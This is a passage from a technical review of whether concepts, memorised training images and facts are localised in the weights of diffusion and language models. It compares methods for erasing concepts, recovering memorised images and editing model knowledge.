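Deleting 0.1% of the weights cut a classifier's accuracy on English springers from 93.8% to 1.4%, and its accuracy on the other nine classes from 76.4% to 71.9%. Averaged over ten such deletions, one for each class, accuracy fell from 78.2% to 1.8% on the erased class and to 71.2% on the others. In the same test, UCE left accuracy at 3.3% on the erased class and 78.9% on the others. Deleting 0.075% of the weights to erase nudity cut the exposed body parts that a detector found from 798 to 43 and hardly changed the CLIP score on ordinary captions.

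Nguyen and colleagues hypothesize that removing a few weights stops the model from generating a concept and leaves other concepts unaffected. The results support the first claim well, but the second is only roughly true. Other classes lost seven points on average, and removing Rembrandt's style could also alter Caravaggio's. The researchers accept that some weights serve several concepts. When they varied the number of deletions, other classes lost the most after the erased class had nearly disappeared.

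Erasure was less complete in some other models. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the classifier still recognised 38% of churches, down from 90.6%. Deleting up to 0.03% of the weights reduced nudity detections by 87% in Stable Diffusion XL and by 69% in Stable Diffusion 3.5.

### Weights that suppress a concept

The classifier recognised only 7.2% of the cassette players that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated. Nguyen and colleagues took five photographs of cassette players, redefined $J$ as the model's denoising accuracy on those photographs, and deleted the weights with the most negative scores. Recognition rose to 27.6%, while accuracy on other classes fell from 86.1% to 82.4%. The same procedure raised recognition of chain saws from 69.0% to 98.2% and of churches from 76.2% to 93.8%.

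The model draws a concept more recognisably without some weights, but this doesn't show that their function is to suppress it. Unless the slopes are all zero, a network with hundreds of millions of weights will almost certainly have some negative scores for any concept, because the model would fit those five photographs better if some weights were closer to zero. Choosing which weights to delete is also a mild form of training on the photographs. The team had picked photographs that the same classifier already recognised, which may have pushed the generated images towards what that classifier recognises.

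A further test enlarged the suppressing weights instead of deleting them. Multiplying them by 1.5 did not change average accuracy. Multiplying them by 2 cut recognition of the target class to 3.5% and of the other classes to 70.6%, and multiplying them by 3 cut recognition of the other classes to 35.8%. Under the straight-line approximation, a factor of 1.5 should change $J$ half as much as a factor of 2. A classifier's yes-or-no answers can hide gradual change, but the jump from no effect to near-complete erasure of the target class is a reason not to treat the scores as fixed amounts of a concept.

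### Few weights in many layers

A concept is sparse if a small share of the units carries it, and local if those units sit together in one place. In a network of 16 layers with a million weights each, a concept that uses 1,000 weights in every layer is sparse but not local, while one that uses all the weights of a single layer is local but much less sparse.

| | Share of weights | Layers involved |
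|---|---|---|
| 1,000 weights in every layer | 0.1% | 16 of 16 |
| Every weight in one layer | 6.25% | 1 of 16 |

The concept in the top row is about 60 times more concentrated when counted by individual weights, but it is spread as widely as possible across layers.

CAD's deletions resemble the top row. The method removes at most 0.1% of the weights in each row of a layer's matrix, so a row of 5,120 weights can lose about five. The paper's main results match, class by class, its figures for deletions in fully connected layers alone, so the deleted weights evidently lie in those 16 layers, which run from the first down-block to the last up-block. Together these layers have roughly 150 million weights, so the method can still delete up to about 150,000.

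The cap forces some of this spread. Even if a single layer held the whole springer concept, CAD could delete only a few weights from each of its rows and would have to take the rest from elsewhere. The experiment therefore can't establish how the concept is distributed over layers. To show that one layer held it, the researchers would have had to confine the deletions to that layer and erase the springer just as cleanly. Their result is compatible with causal tracing, in which many layers could restore a concept.

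They also ran the deletions separately in four parts of the U-Net. The table gives average accuracy over the ten classes.

| Where the weights were deleted | Erased class | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected layers | 1.8% | 71.2% |
| Self-attention | 5.3% | 58.0% |
| Cross-attention | 25.4% | 42.3% |
| Residual connections | 19.0% | 20.9% |

Deleting weights in cross-attention erased less and did far more damage than deleting weights in the fully connected layers. Nguyen and colleagues infer that weights outside the fully connected layers are highly entangled, meaning that each contributes to many concepts. This seems to count against Bae and colleagues' claim that concepts are stored in the output-value matrices of cross-attention.

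But a single weight is a poor unit for an attention head. Take any rotation $R$ of the head's value space and replace $W_V$ with $W_VR$ and $W_O$ with $R^{\top}W_O$. The output-value matrix is unchanged because the two rotations cancel:

$$W_VR\,R^{\top}W_O=W_VW_O$$

Rotating the space between the two matrices changes nearly every individual weight but leaves their product, and so the model's pictures, exactly the same. A concept could sit in a few weights before the rotation and be spread over all of them afterward. Bae and colleagues' singular directions avoid this problem because they depend only on the product. In a fully connected layer, a nonlinear function acts on each hidden unit separately, so the same kind of rotation would change the output, and single weights mean more there. The table is therefore weak evidence that cross-attention lacks concepts, though it shows that zeroing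 cross-attention weights is a bad way to remove a concept.

Work on erasure uses many other units. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) lists methods that select single weights, neurons in the value projections, modules of the text encoder or whole transformer blocks. Some papers describe a concept as both concentrated and distributed, and the two descriptions can both be true. *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs* (2026) first describes a concept as concentrated in a sparse subset of the cross-attention weights, and later as distributed across the cross-attention matrices.

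The opposite pattern, localization by layer, also occurs. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in FLUX.1, removing everything block 18 adds to the image removes attributes such as curly hair, while removing its contribution at just one of the 4,096 image positions makes no visible difference. By this test, the attribute depends on block 18 but is spread across the image. The block has many weights, however, and other blocks could be just as necessary.

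### The neurons of ConceptPrune

Before CAD, Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024), in *ConceptPrune*, had erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.5 by deleting what they call skilled neurons. These are in fact single weights in the second matrix of each of the 16 fully connected layers. The score needs no gradient:

$$S_{ij}=\lvert W_{ij}\rvert\,\lVert h_j\rVert$$

Here $h_j$ is the activity of hidden unit $j$ over a set of prompts. The researchers computed the scores for prompts such as "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" and for plain prompts such as "a cat". They deleted a weight if its score for the Van Gogh prompts was in the top 2% of its row and higher than its score for the plain prompts. Weights chosen during the first 10 of 50 denoising steps were enough.

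Since $\lvert W_{ij}\rvert$ is the same for both sets of prompts, comparing them depends only on whether hidden unit $j$ is more active for Van Gogh. So although the method counts weights, its choice is specific to a concept only through the activity of the hidden units. Unlike CAD's gradient, the method also does not account for what the rest of the network does with the output.

The deleted weights made up less than 3% of the matrices considered, or about 0.12% of the whole model. That is still around a million weights, again spread over every fully connected layer. Averaged over ten object classes, accuracy fell to 1.8% on the erased class and was 80.4% on the others. Nguyen and colleagues got worse results when they ran ConceptPrune on version 1.4, with accuracy of 13.3% on the erased class and 66.0% on the others. They had to choose one threshold themselves because the original paper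 doesn't report it, so the comparison may be unfair to ConceptPrune.

Chavhan and colleagues also reversed the deletion, removing the weights that scored higher for the plain prompts. The object disappeared and Van Gogh's style stayed. This is better evidence that the choice of weights matters, because general damage to the network would not produce both results, although the evidence consists of examples. Closely related concepts were not fully separated, and erasing the English springer also removed a few other breeds of dog.

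### Splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder divides up activations instead of weights. It is a small separate network that learns to rewrite an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

$$x\approx b+\sum_i z_i\,d_i$$

The directions $d_i$ are the features, $b$ is a constant vector, and only a few of the strengths $z_i$ are above zero for any one input. Ideally, each feature responds to something people can name. To erase a concept, researchers find its features and reduce or reverse their strengths while the model runs.

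Several features often respond to one concept. In *SAEmnesia*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) tried to tie each concept to a single feature. They worked on one attention block in the up-blocks of Stable Diffusion 1.5, starting from SAeUron, an autoencoder trained without labels. For each concept they picked the feature with the highest score, defined as its share of total activation when the concept is present minus its share when the concept is absent. They then trained the autoencoder further so that this feature would respond strongly whenever the prompt named the concept.

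This training raised the top feature's score for "flowers" from 0.0166, not far above many others, to 0.0404, which stood out clearly. Reversing one feature now removed an object in 94.7% of images, compared with 87.2% for SAeUron, and left other objects intact more often. Finding the right setting took 7 trials per concept instead of 210, because the search no longer had to cover how many features to change.

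The need for this forcing implies that the features found without labels did not correspond to concepts one to one. The number of features per concept depends on the autoencoder, so it does not show that the diffusion model itself spreads each concept over many parts. Cassano and colleagues left the diffusion model unchanged and retrained only the autoencoder, which could then describe the same activations with one main feature per object. The number also depends on the autoencoder's training labels. Nudity took two features because the training prompts were "naked man" and "naked woman".

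The number of features a concept takes also depends on the size of the autoencoder. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines feature splitting as what happens when several narrower features in a larger autoencoder replace one broad feature in a small one. A claim that Van Gogh's style takes 50 features therefore means little without the total number of features in the autoencoder.

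Layers can be compared if they share a single list of features. Lei and Yao (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained one autoencoder with 10,240 features on four blocks of Stable Diffusion XL and all 50 denoising steps. It captured about 60% of the variation in what the blocks add. Where a concept was active also depended on the denoising step. Early on, most of its activity was in a down-block. The share in the mid-block and an up-block then grew, and different features became dominant.

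One feature in the mid-block ranked among the top ten for cats, dogs and horses, and was active where the animal's body appeared in the picture. Suppressing a feature like this can affect all three animals. Styles were harder to isolate. Increasing the number of suppressed features from 10 to 50 per block generally weakened Van Gogh's and Monet's styles but didn't fully remove them. Choosing the features may be part of the difficulty, since about three of the top ten for an object changed when Lei and Yao changed the random noise.

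### Tracing a feature back through earlier layers

An ordinary sparse autoencoder describes one place in the network but doesn't show how the features there arise. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traces features back through the MLPs of FLUX.1 schnell using transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input. Replacing each MLP with its transcoder, plus an error term for what the transcoder misses, links features from layer to layer.

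For one prompt and one denoising step, they also froze the attention weights and the scaling in the normalisation layers. With the set of active features held fixed, the network becomes linear, and the input to a later feature splits exactly into contributions:

$$\text{contribution}=\text{activation of the earlier feature}\times\text{slope of the later one}$$

This is the same product that CAD uses, with activations in place of weights. It has no curvature error as long as the frozen parts stay frozen. In a real run, suppressing a feature can switch other features on or off and change the attention, so the researchers had to test their explanations by intervening.

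The prompt "a baseball bat on a table" shows how a ranking can miss part of a concept. Five features responded to the words "baseball bat". Tracing found five more that responded to related words, such as "batter" and "glove", but not to the bat itself. A search for features that respond to the name would have found only the first five. Annotators who did not know which intervention they were judging compared images from 16 prompts. Suppressing the related features left the shape but removed what made it a baseball bat in 87.5% of images, compared with 27.1% when the bat's own features were suppressed. Suppressing the bat's own features replaced or removed the object in 45.8% of images, compared with 6.3% for the related features.

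Tracing also revealed a more specific case of suppression than CAD's negative scores did. One feature responded to the word "dog" and contributed negatively to features for cats. Reversing this feature alone turned no dogs into cats in 36 images. Suppressing the dog features alone removed the dog in 29 images but produced a cat in only one. Doing both produced a cat in 13. The combined test used a weaker setting for the dog features, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reversing the first feature, but the result would be hard to explain if that feature did nothing.

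The most useful example for the question of location is a watercolour feature at layer 11, which Mazur and colleagues traced to five earlier features at layers 6 to 10. Two came from the text tokens and responded to phrases about pastel colours and light haze. The other three came from the image tokens and included features for steam and multicoloured objects. None concerned the subject of the picture. Strengthening all five made a painting of a cat looser and more washed out, and weakening them made it more realistic, with the cat still there.

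Watercolour is both sparse and distributed here. The feature that seems to represent it has five main sources, out of thousands of features, spread over five earlier layers. The researchers offer this case as an illustration and did not include it in the blind tests. The list of sources is probably incomplete, since for image-side features, earlier features accounted for an average of 46% of the traced input and approximation errors for 30%. The traced feature is in the 12th of 57 blocks, so later blocks still have to turn it into a painting.

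## Where memorised training images sit

Memorised training images allow a sharper test than styles and objects, because researchers can compare the output with an original instead of relying on a classifier, a CLIP score or someone's opinion. In verbatim memorisation, the model reproduces a training image almost pixel for pixel, whatever the starting noise. Stable Diffusion 1.4 does this for about a hundred known images when given the right captions. In template memorisation, the model copies a composition but varies details, such as the pattern on a phone case.

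Researchers usually measure copying with SSCD, the cosine similarity between two pictures' vectors from a network trained to recognise copied images. They commonly count a score above 0.7 as a copy. If an edit has deleted a picture from the weights, no input should bring it back easily, and anyone with the original can check this.

However, almost all the evidence comes from one model. Developers of later models removed duplicates from their training data, and those models copy training images much less.

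### A few neurons for each picture

*Finding NeMo* made the first detailed claim that memorised images have a precise location. Its method, NeMo, looks for neurons in the value layers of cross-attention. A neuron here is one of the numbers that $W_V$ computes from a text vector. NeMo measures memorisation by comparing the first denoising step across different starting noises. For a memorised caption, these first steps are similar because they all move towards the same picture.

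NeMo first selects neurons whose activity on the memorised caption is far from their average on ordinary captions. It switches them off, and if the first denoising steps still look too similar, it relaxes the criterion and selects more. It then switches the neurons back on, first by layer and then one at a time, and keeps in the selection only those that bring the memorisation back.

A median of 4 neurons remained for verbatim images and 21 for template images. For 28 captions, one neuron remained. Switching off the selected neurons lowered the median SSCD score of verbatim images from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers left it at 0.80.

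These counts can understate how many neurons an image depends on, because the second stage looks for a small set that is enough to stop the image from appearing when switched off. Suppose an image appears only if 20 neurons are all active. With all 20 off, NeMo can switch 19 back on without the image returning, so it reports a single neuron. Before the second stage, the medians were 26.5 neurons for verbatim images and 674.5 for template images.

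A single neuron is also too small to hold a picture. A neuron in the first value layer has 768 input weights, and $W_O$ connects it to 320 image features, for a total of 1,088 weights. One compressed image has 16,384 numbers. Yet two neurons in that layer, one associated with pictures of people and the other with podcast covers, accounted for 17% of the verbatim captions. They could plausibly help select the pictures without storing them.

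*Finding NeMo* says that the neurons it identifies trigger the copying of training images, and that other parts of the U-Net, such as convolutional and fully connected layers, carry it out. However, switching off neurons in the convolutional layers did not stop the copying, so the experiment did not locate the parts responsible.

### The pictures come back

*Finding DoRI*, first posted in July 2025 by a team that included several of the same researchers, tested whether pruning had removed the images or only stopped their captions from triggering them. The team pruned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with NeMo and with Wanda, then gave the pruned models other text vectors. Wanda is the weight-scoring rule behind ConceptPrune, which Chavhan and colleagues had also applied to memorised images. The table shows the share of verbatim images that the model still copied in at least one of ten attempts. The rows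 for version 2.0 cover only 32 images.

| Model | Change to the weights | Original caption | Other text vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Fine-tuning of all weights | 0% | 2% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | NeMo | 6% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Wanda | 0% | 53% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Fine-tuning of all weights | 0% | 6% |

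The text input, rather than the model, may have supplied the picture. The input has 77 vectors of 768 numbers, or 59,136 numbers, several times as many as the compressed image. A much longer search found inputs that made the model reproduce every one of 100 ordinary photographs, which confirmed that an input can supply the picture.

They therefore limited the search. Within that limit, 99% of the memorised images appeared after NeMo, compared with no more than 2% of non-memorised images. Even pictures the model had generated from ordinary captions took far more searching than memorised ones. The weights left after pruning must therefore still have held much information about the memorised images.

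Repeating NeMo did not help. The team pruned the neurons NeMo found for the new text vectors and searched again, but after five rounds 99% of the images were still recoverable.

### Three tests of whether memorisation is local

Pruning may have failed because NeMo and Wanda targeted the wrong parts of the network, so its failure does not show that the images have no precise location. *Finding DoRI* therefore tests locality in three ways. For one memorised image, the team collected 100 text vectors that all produce it, where a "text vector" means the whole 77-part input. They compared this set with the captions of 100 different memorised images.

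The first test measured distances between the inputs. The 100 triggers were scattered throughout the text space, further apart on average than random vectors or the vectors of ordinary captions.

The second test fixed the starting noise and measured the average squared distance between the activations that two triggers produced in a layer at the first denoising step. It covered the value layers that NeMo prunes, in the down-blocks and mid-block, and the second fully connected layers that Wanda prunes. In the value layers, activations from different triggers for the same image differed about as much as those from captions for different images. In the fully connected layers, they differed slightly less.

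The third test compares the weights that each pruning method selects for two triggers of the same image, dividing the number of weights in both sets by the number in at least one. For Wanda, this overlap was below 0.6 in most layers. For NeMo, it was about 0.6 in the first layer and above 0.8 in the others, partly because NeMo selected no weights in three of the seven layers and the team counted two empty sets as perfect agreement. Captions for different images gave similar overlaps.

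For the value layers, the second and third tests mostly repeat the first. A value layer multiplies the text vectors by a fixed matrix, so inputs that are far apart will usually produce activations that are far apart. Both pruning methods choose weights based on activations, so each will then choose different weights for those inputs.

The team also measured activations in every other type of U-Net layer, including convolutions and the queries, keys and values of self-attention, and concludes that none of them shows locality. But in layers that process image features directly, captions for different images produced clearly larger differences than triggers for one image, and the gap widened in deeper layers. The team regards this as expected, because runs that end in different pictures have to diverge somewhere. It does mean that activations from different triggers for one picture begin to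 converge inside the network. A shared store could lie where they converge, although runs with the same output would converge in any case.

### Removing the images without assuming a location

*Finding DoRI* proposes fine-tuning all the weights to remove memorised images. The method trains the model to respond to many different triggers for each memorised image with pictures that have similar content but are not copies. It mixes in ordinary images to preserve the model's other abilities. After five passes, only 2% of the memorised images were recoverable, and the Fréchet Inception Distance on ordinary captions improved slightly, from 14.44 to 13.61. Two automatic measures of human preference ranked the fine-tuned model's images below the original's, but a short round of further training closed most of that gap. Two concept-erasure methods left at least 97% of the memorised images recoverable.

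Fine-tuning all the weights would succeed even if each image were stored in one layer, because that layer would be among those trained, so this success does not show that the images were spread over all the weights. The team also tried low-rank adapters, which restrict the change in each layer to a limited number of directions, and these failed even after 50 passes. The team takes this failure as further evidence that memorisation is distributed. But the adapters covered every fully connected layer, and in one version the convolutions too, so they failed mainly because of the restriction within each layer rather than the number of layers covered.

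A less prominent experiment gives better evidence. The team used Wanda to prune a larger share of the weights each time, and searched again for verbatim copies of training images after each increase.

| Share pruned | Images still recoverable | Fréchet Inception Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73% | 16.9 |
| 2% | 54% | 18.2 |
| 3% | 32% | 20.4 |
| 4% | 17% | 23.1 |
| 5% | 8% | 25.5 |
| 10% | 1% | 37.3 |

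The memorised images faded gradually over the pruning steps, while the quality of other pictures fell. If a few weights held each image and Wanda ranked them near the top, the images should have vanished at the first or second step. Pruning 10% also damaged the things that the memorised images showed, such as a woman's face. These results could mean that the images are stored across many weights that also help produce other pictures. They could also mean that each image is stored in a few weights that Wanda ranks badly, since pruning enough weights will eventually remove the right ones.

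### Which part of the prompt sets off the copy

Three papers from 2026 return to the attention layers and find memorisation strongly localised there. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, examined which of the 77 text vectors matter for 458 memorised captions in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The tokenizer adds an end marker after the words and repeats it to fill the remaining places. Each position in CLIP's text encoder attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the vector at the first end marker can summarise the whole caption, and the vectors after it are near copies. All the known memorised captions are shorter than 40 tokens, which leaves more than 30 copies.

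When Kim and No kept the word vectors but set the end marker and filler vectors to zero, the image barely resembled the one from the full caption, with an SSCD score of 0.04. When they set the word vectors to zero instead, the score was 0.42. That is below the 0.5 they require for a copy, so the word vectors contribute something, but most of the composition survived. Replacing the filler with exclamation marks and blanking out the end marker suppressed the copying without changing the model's weights.

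They also report that exact copying largely disappears in Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose tokenizer does not fill empty positions in the prompt with the end marker. But the 2.x models were also trained on data with many duplicates removed, which could itself have reduced copying and so weakens this evidence for their explanation.

Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2026) found in *You Don't Need All That Attention* that the token positions that matter vary from prompt to prompt. In verbatim memorisation, attention spikes at the end marker, but it often spikes more sharply at other tokens. In template memorisation in Stable Diffusion 2.0, the end marker gets no more attention than usual. They also followed one memorised caption through the U-Net and found that attention to the end marker stayed high in the down-blocks and mid-block, whereas for ordinary captions it soon faded.

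The method finds the spikes for each prompt and reduces the attention scores there. For 72 strongly memorised verbatim images, this cut the average SSCD score from 0.875 to 0.109. For template images in version 1.4, the score fell only from 0.776 to 0.530.

### The claim for a few attention heads

*Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* makes the strongest recent claim for locality. It scores each cross-attention head by how much the prompt changes its attention map:

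$$S=1-\cos\bigl(A^{c},A^{u}\bigr)$$

Here $A^c$ is the map with the caption and $A^u$ is the map with an empty prompt, each written as one long vector. For memorised captions, a few heads in the first four layers had unusually high scores. Silencing the three highest-scoring heads in a layer greatly reduced copying. Silencing three random heads reduced it moderately, and silencing the three lowest-scoring heads hardly affected it.

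For each selected head, the full method takes the difference between the head's outputs with and without the caption, and removes the part of the head's output that lies along that difference. The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion 1.4, averaged over verbatim and template images.

| Layers changed | SSCD score | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| First four | 0.16 | 0.26 |
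| Other twelve | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| All sixteen | 0.07 | 0.17 |

Changing the first four layers is the better way to stop the model from copying training images, since the pictures still match their captions fairly well. But changing the other twelve layers reduces copying nearly as much, which is hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's title. Caption information evidently passes through both groups of layers, and the intervention removes exactly the part of a head's output that depends on the caption.

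The paper also reports that the heads its method picks contain 61% of the neurons that NeMo selects, and 77% of those in the first four layers. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has eight heads per layer and the method picks three, so chance would give about 38% in those layers. The agreement is therefore above chance but moderate. A test on Stable Diffusion 3 adds little, because only 32 of the 500 captions produced even a weak resemblance to the training image, with an average score of 0.34 before any change.

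Zhao and colleagues got a different result when they restricted their own method to selected heads. For verbatim images, the SSCD score fell only to about 0.3, compared with about 0.1 when they changed every head in the same blocks. They chose heads by how sharply each one focused on the trigger token, and they reduced attention scores instead of removing part of the output, so the two experiments may have picked different heads. Even so, a claim that a handful of heads hold the images should not depend so much on how those heads are chosen.

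### One route or every route

The 2026 papers and *Finding DoRI* measure different things, so the recovery results in *Finding DoRI* are compatible with theirs. The 2026 papers start with a caption known to produce a copy of a training image and find where its influence can be interrupted. *Finding DoRI* tests whether any other input still produces that image. A caption can act through a few heads and neurons while other inputs reach the same image by other paths. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that someone with access to the weights could still retrieve the images after their method is applied.

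*Finding DoRI* also goes further than its evidence when it treats scattered triggers as a sign of scattered storage. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, analyse a small denoising network in which the opposite is true. It has one hidden layer and no text input:

$$f(x)=W_2\,\bigl[W_1^{\top}x\bigr]_+$$

The brackets set negative numbers to zero. The researchers prove that if the network has at least as many hidden units as training images, and the images are well separated, one solution that training can reach is

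$$W_1=W_2=(r_1x_1,\;\dots,\;r_nx_n,\;0,\;\dots,\;0)$$

where the $x_i$ are the training images and the $r_i$ are scaling factors. Multiplying this out gives

$$f(x)=\sum_i r_i^2\,x_i\,[x_i\cdot x]_+$$

This is an associative memory that maps each training image to itself and stores each one in a single hidden unit. Any input that overlaps positively with one training image and with no other returns that image, up to a scaling factor. A huge range of inputs can therefore retrieve the same image, much as many starting points lead to one attractor when the whole denoiser is treated as a memory.

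The researchers found a similar pattern in Stable Diffusion 1.4, where memorised images produce high activity in a few units of an intermediate layer. *Finding DoRI* cites this work to explain that triggers are so common because an input only has to steer the model towards that internal state. If so, the state itself could be quite local even though the triggers are spread out. The theorem doesn't settle this for real models, since it covers a tiny network at one noise level and other solutions spread each picture over several units.

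A transplant of layers, like the one suggested earlier for Van Gogh's style, could show where the images are stored. The fine-tuning in *Finding DoRI* already provides the two models needed, versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that differ mainly in whether they can reproduce the memorised images. Researchers could copy one group of layers at a time from the original model into the cleaned one and run a new search for the images after each transplant. If the value layers of the first four cross-attention layers were enough to bring a picture back, they would hold more than a trigger. If the picture returned only with the fully connected layers or the convolutions, it would be stored there. If bringing it back took most of the network, *Finding DoRI* would be right about storage as well as triggers.

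A particular photograph is very unlikely to reappear by accident, so its reappearance would be strong evidence. Its failure to reappear would be harder to interpret, because fine-tuning changed all the layers together and the original layers may no longer work with the fine-tuned ones. An easier first step would be to suppress the heads selected in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* and test the model with text vectors other than those of the original captions.

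### From single pictures to general concepts

The second half of Zhang and colleagues' theory suggests that the counts of neurons and heads should not carry over to general concepts. When many training images are similar, the best weights have each group of hidden units hold the main directions in which a cluster of images varies, rather than individual images, and a typical input activates many units moderately. When they trained their small network on five photographs of faces, the columns of the weight matrix were recognisable copies of the photographs. With 10,000 photographs, the columns captured general patterns of variation, and the network produced new faces. They argue that large models memorise where examples are scarce and generalise where they are plentiful.

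Van Gogh's work probably falls on both sides of this line. After Xiong and colleagues erased the painter's name, the model could still produce *The Starry Night*, which they attributed to memorisation. A model trained on many reproductions of one canvas may store it as a single picture. It learned his general style from many different paintings, and on this theory the style would be spread over many shared units. A search like NeMo's might find a few neurons that trigger *The Starry Night*, but counting them would reveal little about how many weights produce his brushstrokes in a new picture.

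The distinction between a trigger and a store also applies to concepts, and probably matters more for them. One caption usually retrieves a memorised photograph, while a style can be retrieved by the painter's name, the titles of his works, or any description that a user might think of. Researchers can check a suspected copy of a photograph against the original, but they have no such clean check for a style, because a new painting in Van Gogh's manner has no original.

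## Whether a successful edit shows where knowledge was stored

When TIME or UCE changes what a prompt produces, that does not by itself show that the edited weights held the old concept. The idea that a successful edit reveals where knowledge was stored became popular in research on language models, where researchers also first tested it seriously. Facts are easier to test than styles because the answer is a word, so a researcher can directly measure the probability that a model assigns to "Seattle", without a CLIP score or a human judge.

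### Feed-forward layers as memories

A transformer language model alternates attention layers with MLPs, which this literature also calls feed-forward layers. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that an MLP can be written as a sum over its hidden units:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

Each unit has a stored input $k_i$, a row of the first weight matrix, and a stored output $v_i$, a row of the second. The function $f$ sets negative numbers to zero, so a unit adds its output only when the dot product of $x$ and its stored input is positive.

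"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 units in each layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen units, graduate students looked for patterns in the 25 training passages that activated it most strongly. They found at least one pattern for every unit. In the lower layers the patterns mostly concerned wording, such as passages ending in "substitutes". In the upper layers they more often concerned topics, such as television shows.

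The stored outputs were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues converted each one into a ranking of possible next words, then compared the top word with the actual next word in the passage that activated the unit most strongly. In the upper layers, the words matched for up to 3.5% of units, which is thousands of times better than chance but still leaves most units not predicting the word. A typical passage also activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's units, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word differed from the top word of every unit in it. So an MLP does behave like a memory, but its output usually combines hundreds of entries, few of which look like facts.

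### Changing Pierre Curie's profession

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried to find facts and then change them. They ran causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Basu and colleagues later adapted this method to images. Adding noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle", lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. At the subject's last token, restoring the original MLP outputs in the middle layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6.

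They concluded that the middle MLPs take in a vector for the subject and return the information the model has stored about it, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the sentence. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well.

To test this, Meng and colleagues edited a single MLP with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats the MLP's second matrix as a linear associative memory and adds one outer product to it. Bau and colleagues had found a similar update for GANs by numerical optimization, but Meng and colleagues could derive theirs in closed form because the layer is fully connected. The stored input is the hidden activity at the subject's last token, averaged over 50 random opening phrases. They used gradient descent to search for a new stored output that makes the model give the new answer without changing its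 general description of the subject.

One edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The edited model then generated text in which Curie had collaborated with a fellow physician, Joseph Lister, and had invented the first vaccine. It still placed Robert Millikan, another physicist, in astronomy.

Meng and colleagues then made 7,500 such edits with ROME, one at a time. The new answer became more probable than the old one for all but a few of the original prompts and for 96.4% of paraphrases. They also tested similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed. The true answer was more probable than the new one in 75.4% of these cases, down from 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning one layer also changed nearly every fact, but it reduced the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%. When the researchers varied the layer they edited, ROME worked best in the middle layers that tracing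 had identified, which they took as confirmation that the facts were stored there.

The edit supplied one vector that moved the model's representation of Curie towards medicine. It contained nothing about Lister or vaccines, and the rest of the network produced those details from associations it had already learned. ROME resembles TIME in this respect.

### Edits also work where tracing finds little

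Tracing and editing agreed when results were averaged over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) examined whether they also agreed for individual facts. If tracing shows that a model stores one fact in layer 5 and another in layer 17, editing layer 5 should work better on the first fact than on the second.

Their main model was GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. They used 652 facts that it already knew, taken from CounterFact, the dataset that Meng and colleagues had built. For each fact, they restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time and measured how much of the lost probability came back. They also edited the fact separately at nine layers, from the first to the last, and scored each edit by

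$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer. A score of 1 means that the model became certain of it.

ROME's average edit success was over 96% at every layer tested except the last. In this model, ROME usually edits within layers 4 to 9, as does its successor MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers and can change many facts at once. Yet tracing placed many facts outside that range. Some had tracing effects that peaked in layers 1 to 3, and others in layers 16 to 20. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of its edit was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero.

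Hase and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in edit success they could predict from the choice of layer, from the tracing effect at that layer, or from both. The table gives some of their results for GPT-J.

| Edit and measure | Method | Layer alone | Tracing alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answer, original prompt | ROME | 94.7% | 1.6% | 94.8% |
| New answer, paraphrases | ROME | 27.9% | 0.1% | 30.3% |
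| New answer, similar subjects spared | ROME | 1.1% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Old answer erased | ROME | 85.7% | 1.9% | 85.8% |
| True answer from a damaged prompt | Fine-tuning of five layers | 63.4% | 10.0% | 66.6% |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because scores were above 96% at eight of the nine layers, which left hardly any variation for tracing to predict. The failures at the last layer probably account for most of the 94.7%. For the paraphrase results, the layer explains only 27.9% of the variation, which leaves plenty for tracing to explain, but adding tracing raises the figure by just 2.4 points.

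They also tried to make the editing task more like tracing. Besides inserting a false answer, they erased the true one, strengthened it, or replaced it with the model's output when noise obscured the subject. In the variant closest to tracing, they trained the model to output the true answer when the subject was obscured by the same kind of noise used in tracing experiments. They ran every task with ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of one layer or five. Across all combinations, tracing results explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variation in edit success than the choice of layer alone, and that maximum came from the variant closest to tracing.

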